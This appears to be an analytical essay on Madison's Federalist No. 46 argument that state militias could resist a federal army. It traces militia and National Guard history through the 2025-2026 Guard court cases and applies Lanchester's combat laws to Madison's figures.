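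The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave this idea its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the proportion of a population that a state uses for military purposes. He argued that inequality tends to be lower where the ratio is high, because rulers depend on the service of many people who know how to fight. Where a small class of specialists does the fighting, as medieval knights did, it can keep wealth and privilege for itself. Madison's America had a very low ratio if only its 700 regulars are counted. But Madison's confidence in American liberty rested on the militia, which he put at half a million men, or about 13 per cent of the population, a very high ratio.

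Onorato and his co-authors trace the general idea back to an Athenian text of the fifth century BC and mention several modern cases that seem to fit. France abolished the nobles' privileges shortly before raising its revolutionary armies, a handful of countries adopted universal suffrage during the First World War, and the Chinese Communists broke up the landlords' estates while recruiting peasants in the 1940s. They also cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the income share of the richest, and older work arguing that those wars helped create the welfare state.

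Their own data offer some support for Andreski's claim that military service leads to political rights. Wartime democracies put about 1.3 percentage points more of their people under arms than other great powers did, after allowing for wealth, population and railways. But this tests the reverse, whether political rights help a government raise soldiers. If voters are more willing to fight for a government they chose, the correlation would appear even if military service had never led to voting rights.

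There are many exceptions to the link between mass military service and political rights. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874, more than thirty years before it had a national parliament, and Soviet citizens had no free elections under Stalin despite his mass army. The Netherlands and Sweden stayed neutral in the First World War and still introduced universal suffrage around its end, although the Dutch kept their army mobilised throughout. Gains could also be reversed. Nearly 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred the states from denying the vote on grounds of race. By the early twentieth century, the southern states had taken the vote away from most Black men by other means. Mass service seems to have strengthened the case for rights where people could already organise and press for them, but it did not guarantee them.

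The demobilization after 1945 shows a kind of leverage that Madison's ratio misses. At the end of the war, the United States had by far the largest armed forces in its history, and fewer than two able civilians for each person in uniform. Soldiers overseas demonstrated in early 1946 to demand a faster return home, their families wrote to Congress, and within two years of the victory the forces had shrunk to about 1.6 million. The country ended conscription in 1973. Its citizens now outnumber its soldiers by far more than Madison calculated, but on Andreski's reasoning they have lost some of their bargaining power, because the government needs so few of them to serve and would need even fewer if its force were automated.

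## The militia under state officers

Citizens can outnumber an army and still lose to it if they lack weapons, officers or the will to resist. Madison assumed that Americans would have all of these and that in a crisis the militia would obey the states. The Anti-Federalists doubted this, because the Constitution gave Congress so much power over the militia. They thought a Congress that meant to seize power would neutralize the militia long before it raised a large army.

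### How Congress might disable the militia

In *Virginia Ratifying Convention*, Patrick Henry objected on 5 June 1788 that the Constitution left it to Congress to provide for arming the militia, and that Congress "may or may not furnish" the weapons. The states would still appoint the officers, but Henry thought it ridiculous to appoint officers over men who had neither arms nor training.

Nine days later George Mason explained how a government could disarm people without their noticing. He recalled that a governor of Pennsylvania had once advised the British to weaken the American militia by neglecting it until it decayed (*Debate in Virginia Ratifying Convention*, The Founders' Constitution). Mason agreed that Congress needed some power over the militia, but he wanted a declaration that the states could arm and train their own men if Congress failed to.

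Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate who had opposed the Constitution at the Philadelphia convention, expected citizens to welcome neglect of the militia because it would free them from militia duty. He also warned in *Genuine Information* that if a state tried to prepare its militia to resist, Congress would call this treason and send in troops. He reported that some delegates had openly said the states would be hostile to the federal government and ought to be at its mercy. His bitter opposition is a reason to treat this report with caution. If it is accurate, some of the Constitution's supporters had foreseen the kind of resistance Madison described and wanted to prevent it.

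An Anti-Federalist writing as the Federal Farmer was more worried about a select militia. In *Federal Farmer, no. 3*, reprinted in *The Founders' Constitution*, he supposed that Congress trained a fifth or an eighth of the men able to bear arms, mostly young men with little property, and let the rest decline. The trained men would "answer all the purposes of an army", and the others would be defenceless. Madison's federal army took one able man in 25, so the select militia would be three to five times larger. If it sided with Congress, there would be only three to five other able men for each man in the two forces together, and few of those others would have useful weapons or training.

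The Federal Farmer proposed several safeguards in a later letter, dated four days before No. 46 (*Federal Farmer 18*, Teaching American History). He wanted the Constitution to require a well-armed militia that included all men capable of bearing arms. A state's militia could stay in federal service beyond a fixed period only if its legislature agreed. Congress could directly raise up to 2,000 regulars in peacetime and 12,000 in war, and would have to ask the states for any more.

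Congress might also call the militia away. At Philadelphia, Martin had tried to limit how many of a state's militiamen Congress could send outside the state without its legislature's consent, but the convention rejected this. Supporters of the Constitution mocked their opponents for fearing that Congress would both overuse and neglect the militia. Martin replied in *Letters, no. 3* that the two fears were consistent, because a government might harass militiamen with distant service until they were glad to let regular troops replace them.

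In the Virginia convention, Madison answered that the power to arm the militia was "concurrent, and not exclusive", so the states would keep the power they already had. He added that the states had neglected their militias while they had sole charge of them. John Marshall, later chief justice of the United States, made the same legal point on June 16, 1788, and asked whether Virginia could not import arms and give them to its men. Henry replied that if both governments could arm the militia, the people might pay for two sets of weapons. He also asked why the Constitution should not say that the states had this power if everyone agreed that they did.

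Henry's request was reasonable, and the convention recommended an amendment to that effect. CSAC's *Foreign Spectator VIII* contains such a proposal, which would let each state organise, arm and discipline its militia "whensoever congress shall omit or neglect" to do so. Congress left it out of the amendments it sent to the states in 1789. The Heritage Foundation's *Organizing the Militia* notes that the Second Amendment left national control over the militia in place.

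Henry then asked which order the militia should obey if Congress and a state legislature both called it out, and thought the answer was plainly Congress. Madison replied that the states would govern the militia whenever it was not in federal service, but that would not preserve state control if Congress called all of it into service. He refused to make federal calls depend on state consent, because states that had ignored Congress's requests under the Articles would refuse to send militia too. He also pointed out that "a whole state may be in insurrection against the Union".

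In No. 46, Madison relied on a militia that would defy the federal government, but in Virginia he defended a Constitution that gave the militia no right to do so. These positions are compatible if the usurpation is so obvious that nobody cares what the law says. In a less obvious case, militiamen would have to choose between their state and the federal government. Virginia's governor, Edmund Randolph, expected their officers to favour the states that had appointed them.

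### Whose call the militia answered

George Nicholas, another supporter of the Constitution, assured the Virginia convention that only Congress could call out the militia and that the president would never have this power. Four years later Congress gave it to the president. According to Mount Vernon's *Militia Act of 1792*, the first of two acts passed that year let him call out militiamen if a federal judge certified that resistance to federal law was too strong for the courts. Congress intended the act to last only about two years.

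Washington used the act in 1794. Farmers in western Pennsylvania, who sold much of their grain as whiskey, had resisted a federal tax on spirits for three years, and in July several hundred of them burned the house of the regional tax inspector. A Supreme Court justice certified that the courts could not enforce the law. Washington then called for nearly 13,000 militiamen from Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and Virginia. Pennsylvania's governor, Thomas Mifflin, at first argued that his state's courts could handle the unrest, and some men resisted the drafts that filled the quotas. The force assembled anyway, with the governor of Virginia in command, and the rebels dispersed with little fighting.

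In about two months Washington raised roughly half as many men as Madison's imaginary army, and he raised them from the militia that Madison expected to oppose such an army. This shows that militiamen would march against citizens of another state, or of their own, when they thought those citizens were in the wrong. It does not refute No. 46, because an elected Congress had passed the tax and most Americans did not regard it as tyranny. But a government that moved against one unpopular group at a time might get the same help. In 1795 Congress replaced the temporary act with a permanent one and dropped the judge's certificate.

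Meanwhile the militia stayed badly armed. *The U.S. Militia Act of 1792*, the second militia act passed that year, gave each enrolled man six months to provide himself with a good musket but set no federal penalty for failing to. In January 1803 Thomas Jefferson sent the House of Representatives the militia returns he had received and admitted in his *Special Message* that they covered "a small proportion of the whole". Fifteen years after Madison wrote of half a million armed citizens, the federal government did not know how many there were. Two months after Jefferson's message, Congress ordered every state to report its militiamen and their weapons each year.

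In 1808 Congress set aside $200,000 a year to arm the whole militia. The government was paying contractors between ten and fourteen dollars for a musket, so the money would have bought at most 20,000 a year. Arming half a million men would have taken at least 25 years. Congress had neither disarmed the militia, as Mason feared, nor armed it properly. The states could have made up the difference, as Madison and Marshall had said, but most did little. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 63* attributes the neglect to divided control, which let each government leave the work to the other. Martin had also guessed right about the citizens, many of whom resented the musters and the fines for missing them. Massachusetts ended compulsory peacetime service in 1840, other states did the same, and volunteer companies took over much of the militia's work.

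The clearest case of states withholding their militia came in the War of 1812, when the governors of Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island refused President Madison's call for men. All three belonged to the opposing Federalist party. The highest court in Massachusetts advised Governor Caleb Strong that he could decide for himself whether there was an invasion or insurrection that justified the call. The men stayed at home under state officers, much as No. 46 would predict. Madison complained to Congress that if states could do this, the country was not one nation for the purpose that most required it to be.

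In November 1813 the governor of Vermont ordered home a militia brigade serving across Lake Champlain at Plattsburgh, New York. Its officers replied that they were in federal service and that he had no authority over them, although they held state commissions and Randolph had expected such men to follow the state that appointed them.

In *Houston v. Moore* (1820), the Supreme Court accepted that the states kept some power over their militias, as Madison and Marshall had argued, but held that Congress's power was supreme. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, challenged a $96 fine for failing to report in 1814. Justice Joseph Story, writing for a unanimous Court, held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and that his decision binds everyone else. This ruling rejected the Massachusetts judges' view and left a militiaman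 who believed that the president was a usurper with no lawful way to refuse the call.

In November 1832 a South Carolina convention declared two federal tariffs void within the state. The governor enrolled about 25,000 volunteers, while the whole regular army had about 6,000 soldiers. South Carolina had the numerical advantage Madison had described, but no other state joined it, several southern legislatures condemned its doctrine, and about two fifths of the state's own voters had supported Unionist candidates that autumn. Some Unionists formed armed companies and offered to help President Andrew Jackson, who was ready to call on militia from neighbouring states. Congress then lowered the tariff gradually and authorised Jackson to use force, and South Carolina withdrew its declaration. Madison, by then in his eighties, also rejected the claim that one state could cancel a federal law, and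 he had always pictured the states resisting together.

### The test of 1861

At the end of 1860 the regular army had about 16,000 men, most of them at scattered posts in the West. Madison's limit would have allowed an army about twenty times larger. Seven southern states seceded that winter and began to enlist soldiers. After Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter, South Carolina, in April 1861, Abraham Lincoln used the act of 1795 to call for 75,000 militiamen for three months. The governors of Virginia, North Carolina, Tennessee, Arkansas, Kentucky and Missouri refused, and the first four states joined the Confederacy. Many northern governors offered more men than Lincoln asked for.

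By common estimates, the Confederate armies had about 112,000 men by July 1861, seven times the strength of the regular army before the war. State governments had done much of the recruiting in a few months. Most of the soldiers were volunteers in new regiments, and the old compulsory militia by then existed largely on paper. Madison was right that states could quickly turn armed citizens into an army, but they did so without the trained militia that both sides in 1788 had thought essential.

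Most state governments raised troops for Lincoln in the Civil War. By July 1861 the Union armies had about 187,000 men, nearly all in regiments that carried a state's name and had officers commissioned by its governor. The federal government had only 16,000 regulars and could not have reconquered the South without these state regiments.

Madison's premise about allegiance was half right. In the Civil War, white citizens mostly sided with their states, as he expected, but the states took different sides and some split internally. In Missouri, Governor Claiborne Jackson favoured the South and assembled the state militia in a camp near St. Louis. In May 1861 a small force of regulars and a much larger one of local Unionist volunteers captured the camp. By August two men claimed to be Missouri's lawful governor, each with his own troops, so even Missourians who wanted to obey their state's officers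 had to choose between them. Western Virginia broke away to form a new state, and about 100,000 white men from the seceded states fought for the Union.

About half of the Black soldiers in the Union army came from the seceded states, and most of these men had been enslaved. Madison's count of the militia left out enslaved men. When they could choose, many fought against the state governments that had kept them in slavery.

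The Confederate states did not stay united under their own officers either. The Confederate government began conscription in April 1862, and Governor Joseph Brown of Georgia protected thousands of militia officers from the draft. He argued against Confederate president Jefferson Davis much as the Anti-Federalists had argued against Congress. In 1863 the Union Congress passed its own draft law, which let federal officials enrol men directly instead of relying on the governors.

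Madison imagined nearly all the people opposing Congress and its soldiers, which has never happened. In the Civil War, Lincoln had won a lawful election and usurped nothing, and the seceding states acted mainly to protect slavery. The war is therefore weak evidence about whether a united country could resist a federal army. It does show how much a federal government can enlarge its army when a large part of the country supports it. Madison assumed the army would already be at its maximum size when fighting began, but the Union army grew to about sixty times the size of the prewar regular army within four years.

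The war also led Congress to do what Martin had warned of. In March 1867 it disbanded the militias of nine former Confederate states and forbade those states to form new ones without its permission. These militias included many Confederate veterans, and some had attacked and disarmed freed people, so in this case federal interference protected the liberty of some of the states' residents.

### From state militia to federal reserve

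By the late nineteenth century the volunteer companies were known as the National Guard. Governors used the Guard to police strikes and riots, and the states paid for most of its upkeep. The war with Spain in 1898 exposed how unevenly the states had trained and equipped it. Congress responded with a series of laws that changed who armed and trained the militia and whom its members had to obey.

The Militia Act of 1903, often called the Dick Act after its sponsor, Representative Charles Dick, replaced the 1792 system. It recognised the National Guard as the organised militia and put all other able-bodied men of military age in a reserve militia with no duties. States that accepted federal weapons and money had to hold a fixed number of drills, admit army inspectors and organise their units like the regular army's. In 1906 Congress raised the yearly appropriation to $2 million, ten times the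 figure of 1808. The states had wanted help with arms since 1788, but to get it they had to accept federal control of militia training.

The 1903 law still treated Guardsmen as militia. Because the Constitution lets Congress call out the militia only for purposes at home, government lawyers concluded that it could not fight abroad. In the National Defense Act of 1916, Congress got around this limit by using its power to raise armies. Guardsmen now swore an oath to the United States as well as to their state, received federal pay for drills, and could be drafted into the army as individuals. Officers appointed by a governor had to meet federal standards. When the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson drafted the Guard in this way, and its members were no longer militiamen.

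A 1933 law made the arrangement permanent through dual enlistment. Everyone who joins a state's National Guard also joins the National Guard of the United States, a reserve of the federal forces. Members usually serve the governor, but a lawful presidential order to active duty takes precedence, which answers Henry's question about which call to obey. Their state service is then suspended, and the governor cannot command them until they are released.

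In 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas posted Guardsmen outside Central High School in Little Rock to keep out nine Black students whom a federal court had ordered the school to admit. President Dwight Eisenhower sent regular paratroopers and took the whole Arkansas Guard, about 10,000 men, into federal service. Within weeks, members of the same Guard were escorting the students. The men obeyed whoever lawfully commanded them, although Madison had expected the officers' ties to their state to decide their loyalty.

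In the 1980s several governors objected to sending National Guard units to train in Central America, so Congress removed governors' power to refuse because of the place or purpose of the training. Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued, and in 1990 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. The justices noted that states could still keep separate defence forces that the president could not call into federal service.

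These state defense forces are the nearest modern equivalent of a militia that answers only to a state. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' rights, counts 23 of them and says they are nothing close to a citizen army that could repel a federal invasion. An often-quoted older estimate puts their total membership at about 14,000. Most members are unpaid volunteers, and many units are unarmed and help with floods, medical work and communications.

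The Army and Air National Guard together have about 430,000 members, a third as many as the active forces. The table compares these figures with those in Madison's essay.

| | Federal regulars | Force under state officers | State members for every 100 regulars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madison's estimate | 25,000 to 30,000 | about 500,000 | about 1,700 to 2,000 |
| Today, if the whole Guard obeyed the governors | about 1.3 million | about 430,000 | 33 |
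| Today, state defense forces only | about 1.3 million | about 14,000 | 1 |

The middle row overstates the states' strength, because the president could legally call the Guard into federal service, and the federal government pays for most of the Guard and supplies nearly all its weapons. The federal government also has several hundred thousand reservists who serve no state. The states do have more than 700,000 state and local police officers, a kind of force that barely existed in 1788, but thousands of separate agencies employ them, and they lack the training and equipment to fight an army.

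Tens of millions of men still belong to the unorganised militia under federal law, and many own guns. They far outnumber the active forces, so the militia premise still holds numerically. But they have no units or officers, and most do not know they belong to a militia.

Madison also thought the states would win people's loyalty because they employed more of them. State and local governments still employ more people than the federal government does. Kopel counted about 14.8 million state and local employees in 2008–2009, more than three times the 4.3 million federal employees, including the armed forces. But this is weaker evidence of loyalty than Madison supposed, since a teacher on a state or local payroll may care far more about which party holds the White House than about the powers of the state government.

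### The Guard in court, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles over immigration raids, President Donald Trump took 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes and also sent Marines. According to KIOS's *Behind the front lines of the legal battle against Trump's National Guard* (2026), he used the same seldom-used law, Section 12406 of Title 10, in California, Oregon and Illinois. It lets a president call the Guard into federal service against an invasion or a rebellion, or when he cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces". California sued, and District Judge Charles Breyer ruled for the state. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, drew on *Martin v. Mott* and gave the president's judgement great deference. It suspended Breyer's order, so the troops stayed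 under federal command.

The Supreme Court took a narrower view of the law in the Illinois case on 23 December 2025. By six votes to three, it refused to let Trump use the Guard there over the governor's objection while the lawsuit continued. The majority read "regular forces" to mean the regular military. A president who relies on that part of the law must therefore show that the military may lawfully enforce federal law in the situation, and that even the military could not do so successfully. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 normally forbids the military to enforce the law, and WKNO's *Supreme Court rules against Trump in National Guard case* (2025) quotes the majority's finding that the government had "failed to identify a source of authority". Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that the president has inherent power to protect federal officers and property.

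This was an interim order about one state. Lonsdorf (2025) explained in *SCOTUS rules Trump can't send National Guard to Chicago without governor's permission* that it set no binding precedent, though lower courts tend to look to such orders for guidance. It quickly affected California, where the administration stopped opposing Breyer's order, and the Ninth Circuit let that order take effect and returned the Guard to Newsom's command (Davis Vanguard, *Trump Administration Concedes Court Battle over California National Guard*, 2026). The state had lacked control of those troops for more than six months.

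In its full decision on 23 October 2026, the Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that Trump had exceeded the powers Congress gave him. On the claim of rebellion, the majority looked for a "violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole" and found nothing close to it, according to the L.A. Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The judges warned that the administration's looser definitions would let a president call up troops against almost any resistance, including peaceful protest. They also held that the Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to call out the militia, as Nicholas had told Virginia in 1788. A president therefore has only as much of that power as Congress has delegated to him.

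The majority also found that the unlawful takeover of the Guard violated California's rights under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states or the people the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. RedState's *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat* (2026) reports that the administration tried to drop its appeal and the majority refused to let it, partly to stop it from avoiding a binding precedent and raising the same arguments later. According to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*, the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought the panel should not have ruled on a case the government wanted to abandon. The majority rejected the claim that courts cannot review such orders, which limits how far presidents can rely on *Martin v. Mott*.

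Neither court ruled on a deployment under the Insurrection Act, a much broader law that descends from the acts of 1792 and 1795 and lets a president use both the Guard and regular troops at home. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result in the Illinois case, raised the possibility that the Supreme Court's reading could encourage a president to send regular troops before the Guard. Madison had told the Virginia convention that federal power over the militia was the best way to make a standing army unnecessary.

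The Democratic attorneys general cooperated much as Madison had expected. They had prepared before the 2024 election and worked together almost constantly once the deployments began. Their lawsuits worked because the administration obeyed the courts. But the governors split by party, as they had in 1812. Minutes after the Supreme Court ruled, Louisiana's Republican governor announced that hundreds of Guard troops would go to New Orleans, and Tennessee's governor had already accepted a deployment.

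In *Federalist 29*, Hamilton ridiculed the fear that a president would march Virginia's militia five or six hundred miles to subdue Massachusetts. In October 2025, about 200 members of the Texas National Guard went to Illinois with the Texas governor's approval and over the Illinois governor's objections. A federal judge blocked their deployment within days.

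## When the larger force wins

Madison assumed that if the states united and nearly half a million militiamen took the field under their own officers, 25,000 or 30,000 regulars could not conquer them. His only evidence was the war against Britain, which had ended less than five years before he wrote.

### The militia's record against regulars

In the summer of 1776 General William Howe gathered about 32,000 British and German soldiers near New York, an army slightly larger than the one Madison imagined. Britain sent more troops in later years and still lost. But the militia fought alongside the Continental Army, a force of regulars raised by Congress, and France joined the war in 1778 with money, soldiers and a fleet. At Yorktown in 1781, the last major battle of the war, French soldiers and Continentals each outnumbered the militia, and French warships stopped the Royal Navy from rescuing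 the British garrison.

Madison thought that the people who knew the war best would agree with him, but Washington, who knew it as well as anyone, had a low opinion of the militia. Ten days after militiamen fled from a British landing on Manhattan, he told the president of Congress, in *Letter from George Washington to John Hancock*, that to depend on militia was "resting upon a broken staff". Men fresh from home had no military skill, he wrote, and lost confidence when they faced trained troops. They fell sick in camp, longed to go home, and deserted in such numbers that the regulars began deserting too. If he had to say on oath whether the militia had been more useful or more harmful, he would say harmful. Five days later, according to History.com's *General George Washington complains about his militia* (2009), he blamed reliance on the militia for the loss of Long Island and Manhattan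 in a letter to his plantation manager.

Washington had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted Congress to pay for long enlistments and better officers. Still, one of his remarks bears on Madison's phrase about men "fighting for their common liberties". Washington agreed that people rush to arms when their passions are high, but he wrote that afterward a soldier listens patiently to talk of the good cause and answers that it matters no more to him than to anyone else. He called those who kept serving from principle a "drop in the Ocean".

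Hamilton argued in *The Federalist Papers No. 25*, published five weeks before Madison's essay and under the same pen name, that only a disciplined force could carry on a steady war against a disciplined army. He wrote that the belief that the militia could always defend the country had nearly lost Americans their independence and had wasted millions. He praised the courage the militia had shown on many occasions, but thought the bravest militiamen knew they could not have won the country's liberty alone.

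At Camden, South Carolina, in August 1780, about 2,100 British and Loyalist troops met more than 3,000 Americans. The Virginia and North Carolina militia, who made up most of the American line, fled, many without firing a shot. The Continentals fought on until the British surrounded them.

Five months later, at Cowpens in the same state, General Daniel Morgan planned for the militia's weakness. He put the militiamen in front and asked them to fire only two or three volleys before withdrawing behind his Continentals. The British took the withdrawal for another rout and charged the Continental line in disorder, while American cavalry and the returning militia struck them from the sides. The British lost more than 800 of about 1,100 men, most of them captured.

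Madison, by then president, saw the third battle himself. In August 1814 a British force of about 4,500 marched on Washington, and he rode out to Bladensburg, Maryland, where about 6,000 Americans, nearly all militia, blocked the road. Most of the militia fled when only part of the British force had fought. A few hundred sailors and marines with heavy guns held out longest. The British lost more men than the Americans, but they burned the Capitol and the president's house that night.

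Militia fought well at Cowpens because it had a short task and regulars behind it. The states in Madison's scenario would have no such regulars, since the Constitution forbids a state to keep troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. Many Continental veterans lived in the states in 1788, and their experience would have helped for a generation. But none of these battles tested Madison's ratio. Even at Camden the Americans had only about three men for every two on the British side, and Madison expected at least sixteen to one.

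### Lanchester's two laws

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out two simple equations, now known as Lanchester's laws, for how far numbers can make up for quality. A Russian officer, M. Osipov, independently reached similar results at about the same time. MacKay (2005) explains the reasoning, which needs only school calculus, in *Lanchester combat models*.

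Let M be the number of militiamen still fighting and A the number of regulars. Let m be the number of regulars that one militiaman puts out of action in a unit of time, and a the number of militiamen that one regular puts out of action. If everyone can see and shoot at the enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dM/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −mM

The quantity mM² − aA² therefore never changes during the battle, because its rate of change is 2mM × (−aA) − 2aA × (−mM), and the two terms cancel. If the quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so A must reach zero first and the militia wins. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness per man multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is known as the square law. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more people the enemy must hit to destroy it.

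The linear law applies where extra men bring only one of these advantages. In a fight with spears on a narrow front, the men at the back have to wait their turn. When guns fire blindly into an area, a larger force sends more shells but also fills the area with more targets. In the second case the equations are

dM/dt = −aAM and dA/dt = −mAM

with a and m now measured per target in the area, and the constant quantity is mM − aA. Strength is then simply effectiveness multiplied by numbers. As *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) points out, a small increase in numbers can easily make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear one. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) gives the usual division, with the linear law for ancient hand-to-hand combat and indirect fire and the square law for direct fire.

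MacKay gives an example in which 200 men fight 100 men who are each three times as effective. The larger side's strength is 200², or 40,000, and the smaller side's is 3 × 100², or 30,000, so the larger side wins. But if the smaller side can fight the larger side's two halves one at a time, it beats the first hundred with about 82 men left, then the second with about 58 left.

### Madison's numbers

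Half a million militiamen would outnumber 30,000 regulars by nearly 17 to one. Under the linear law, the regulars would have to be about 17 times as effective per man to win. Under the square law, they would have to be about 278 times as effective, which is the square of the unrounded ratio. If the army had the 39,000 men that one hundredth of the real population would have allowed, the figures would be 13 and 164.

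Soldiers with muskets could hardly have been even 17 times as effective as other men with muskets. A well-drilled soldier could fire about three times a minute, and an untrained man perhaps once. The regulars also had bayonets, more cannon and better order. Camden suggests they were at least about twice as effective, since the square law requires that for 2,100 men to beat 3,000. As long as the militia stood and fought in one body, Madison was right by a wide margin.

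But half a million men could not have fought in one body. In three ranks, with two feet for each man, they would have formed a line more than sixty miles long, while the army's line would have been less than four. A musket was not much use beyond a hundred yards, so most of the militiamen would have been waiting for a place in the line, as in the fight with spears. The linear figure of 17 is therefore probably nearer the truth than 278.

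A commander facing such odds would try to fight the states separately. MacKay shows that if the militia is split into N equal forces and the army meets them one after another, the militia's strength under the square law falls N-fold. Against thirteen state forces of about 38,500 men each, the regulars would need to be only about 21 times as effective as the militia, instead of 278. An army just effective enough to beat all thirteen would lose fewer than 1,200 men against the first state and begin the last battle with about 8,300. An army less than twice as effective as the militia could beat a single state.

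The states' unequal sizes would have helped Madison's argument a little. If each state's share of the militia matched its share of the free white men counted in 1790, Virginia alone would have had about 80,000 men and Delaware about 7,500. The regulars would then need to be about 30 times as effective to beat all thirteen militias in turn. The table shows how much the required advantage depends on whether the militia combines and stays on one side.

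| How the fighting goes | Advantage per man needed by 30,000 regulars | Advantage per man needed by 25,000 regulars |
|---|---|---|
| Linear law, however the militia is divided | 17 | 20 |
| Square law, whole militia at once | 278 | 400 |
| Square law, two halves in turn | 139 | 200 |
| Square law, thirteen states in turn, sized by population | 30 | 43 |
| Square law, thirteen equal states in turn | 21 | 31 |
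| Square law, a quarter of the militia joins the army and the rest combine | 26 | 33 |
| Square law, a hundred bodies of 5,000 men in turn | 3 | 4 |

The row in which a quarter of the militia joins the army uses MacKay's rule for mixed forces, which multiplies the square of the total number by the average effectiveness, and assumes that the defectors fight as well as the militiamen they left. By this measure, losing a quarter of the militia to the other side is about as bad for the states as failing to combine at all. The last row is closest to how militia fought, since 5,000 men is a little less than the American force at Bladensburg. If the regulars could keep meeting forces of that size, an advantage of about three to one would be enough.

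So Madison's case depends heavily on the states combining quickly. MacKay notes that if both sides divide their forces and fight separate, identical battles at the same time, the result is the same as in one large battle. The army gains only if it brings its whole strength against one state before the neighbours arrive. The states had reason to think they could prevent that. In April 1775, within days of the first shots at Lexington and Concord, militiamen from four New England colonies had surrounded the British garrison in Boston. But most of them lived a short march from Boston. Georgia's men would have needed months to walk to New England, and few states would have sent their whole militia away while their own towns were open to attack.

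### How well the laws fit real battles

Lanchester first applied his square law to Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar, the British naval victory of 1805, and meant it to describe fighting between aircraft. When later researchers tested Lanchester's laws on land battles with good records, the results were mixed. MacKay judges that the laws fit poorly to Kursk, the great tank battle of 1943 between Germany and the Soviet Union. He thinks this is to be expected, because the square law describes constant slaughter without tactics, and people can hardly keep careful daily counts in such conditions. Where good counts exist, they usually cover many small engagements.

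*The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) compares Lanchester's square law with a newer model on daily losses. For Kursk, the square law's predictions were worse than using the average for every day. For Iwo Jima, the small Pacific island that American marines took in 1945, it did about as well as the newer model in one of three tests. The defenders there had no reinforcements and nowhere to go, which is about as close as a real battle comes to Lanchester's assumptions.

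Other researchers have used battle data to estimate how much numbers should count. In one version MacKay describes, each side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers raised to some power, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. An analysis of many battles by D. S. Hartley implies a power of only 0.7. With that power, Madison's 30,000 regulars would need to be about seven times as effective as the militiamen, less than half what the linear law requires. MacKay warns that the best-fitting values vary so much between battles that they can't be used to predict the next one.

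The American Civil War is a closer comparison for Madison's militia, because both sides raised most of their soldiers from civilians and gave them similar weapons. Kirkpatrick (2021), in *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, found that the ratio of losses in its battles was inversely proportional to the ratio of the numbers effectively engaged, so a side that got twice as many men into action lost about half as many as its enemy. Lanchester's aimed-fire equations imply the same pattern when the two sides are equally good, but Kirkpatrick found it only for the men who actually got into the fighting, and total numbers were much less informative. A general with half a million men on his rolls and 20,000 on the field should therefore expect the same results as a general who has only 20,000 men.

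The laws also leave out fear. The equations assume that both sides fight until one has nobody left. Real armies usually give up after losing a modest fraction of their men, and the militia at Camden gave up after losing hardly any. If a force runs away at the first volley, it makes little difference whether it outnumbers the enemy two to one or twenty to one. Hamilton and Washington worried that militia would do this.

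In a 2004 book, the political scientist Stephen Biddle made a broader case against counting soldiers. He argued that results depend on what he called force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which an army uses its men and weapons. *Military Power* (2005), a review of the book, describes him as giving force employment as much weight as numbers and technology. Biddle went further and claimed that it mattered more than either in the twentieth century. One of his examples is the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War. Even the most accurate forecast of American casualties was more than twice the real number, and most were more than ten times too high. The forecasters had counted Iraq's soldiers and tanks but underestimated how badly Iraq would use them.

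Biddle argues that by 1914 guns had become so deadly that sending a mass of men across open ground was suicidal. Armies survived by learning to use cover, spread out, suppress the enemy with fire, and move in small groups. Armies that could not do this lost too many men for their numbers to matter. These skills take long training, which puts a citizen army that meets once or twice a year at a disadvantage. But Biddle also thinks analysts who looked only at equipment underrated the North Vietnamese, who fought the United States with poorer weapons and used them well.

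### When the weapons differ

Madison's ratio makes sense only if a militiaman can do roughly as much harm as a soldier. He did not say so, and in 1788 he hardly needed to, because the usual infantry weapon on both sides was a smoothbore musket that a citizen could buy. The regulars would have had more cannon, but some states had cannon too.

Within about a century, the gap in effectiveness between armies could be enormous. At Omdurman in Sudan, in September 1898, about 25,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener faced about 50,000 followers of the Sudanese ruler, the Khalifa. Kitchener had machine guns, modern rifles, artillery and gunboats, while many of his opponents had swords and spears and others had older rifles. About 10,000 of the Khalifa's men died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's. By the square law, this implies that each of Kitchener's soldiers was about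 400 times as effective as each of his opponents, which is more than the 278 times a federal army would have needed to beat Madison's half million fighting as one body. The estimate is rough because it uses only deaths, and the Khalifa's men increased their losses by charging across open ground.

An army might win with a smaller advantage than the ordinary square law requires. MacKay considers a battle between a few very effective troops and a huge number of weak ones. The larger force gains little from its extra numbers because its men struggle to find anyone to shoot at, while the smaller force has targets everywhere. Applied to Madison's forces, MacKay's formula implies that regulars 100 times as effective as the militia would have cut it from 500,000 to about 25,000 by the time they had lost half their own men. Under the ordinary square law, the regulars would have lost.

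In *Heller*, the 2008 gun case that cited No. 46, Scalia accepted that to be as effective as eighteenth-century militias, a militia might now need sophisticated weapons that are very unusual among civilians. He also accepted that small arms in any quantity might be useless against modern bombers and tanks. But he held that this could not change the meaning of the right to bear arms. He raised these points only as possibilities and did not examine any military evidence for them.

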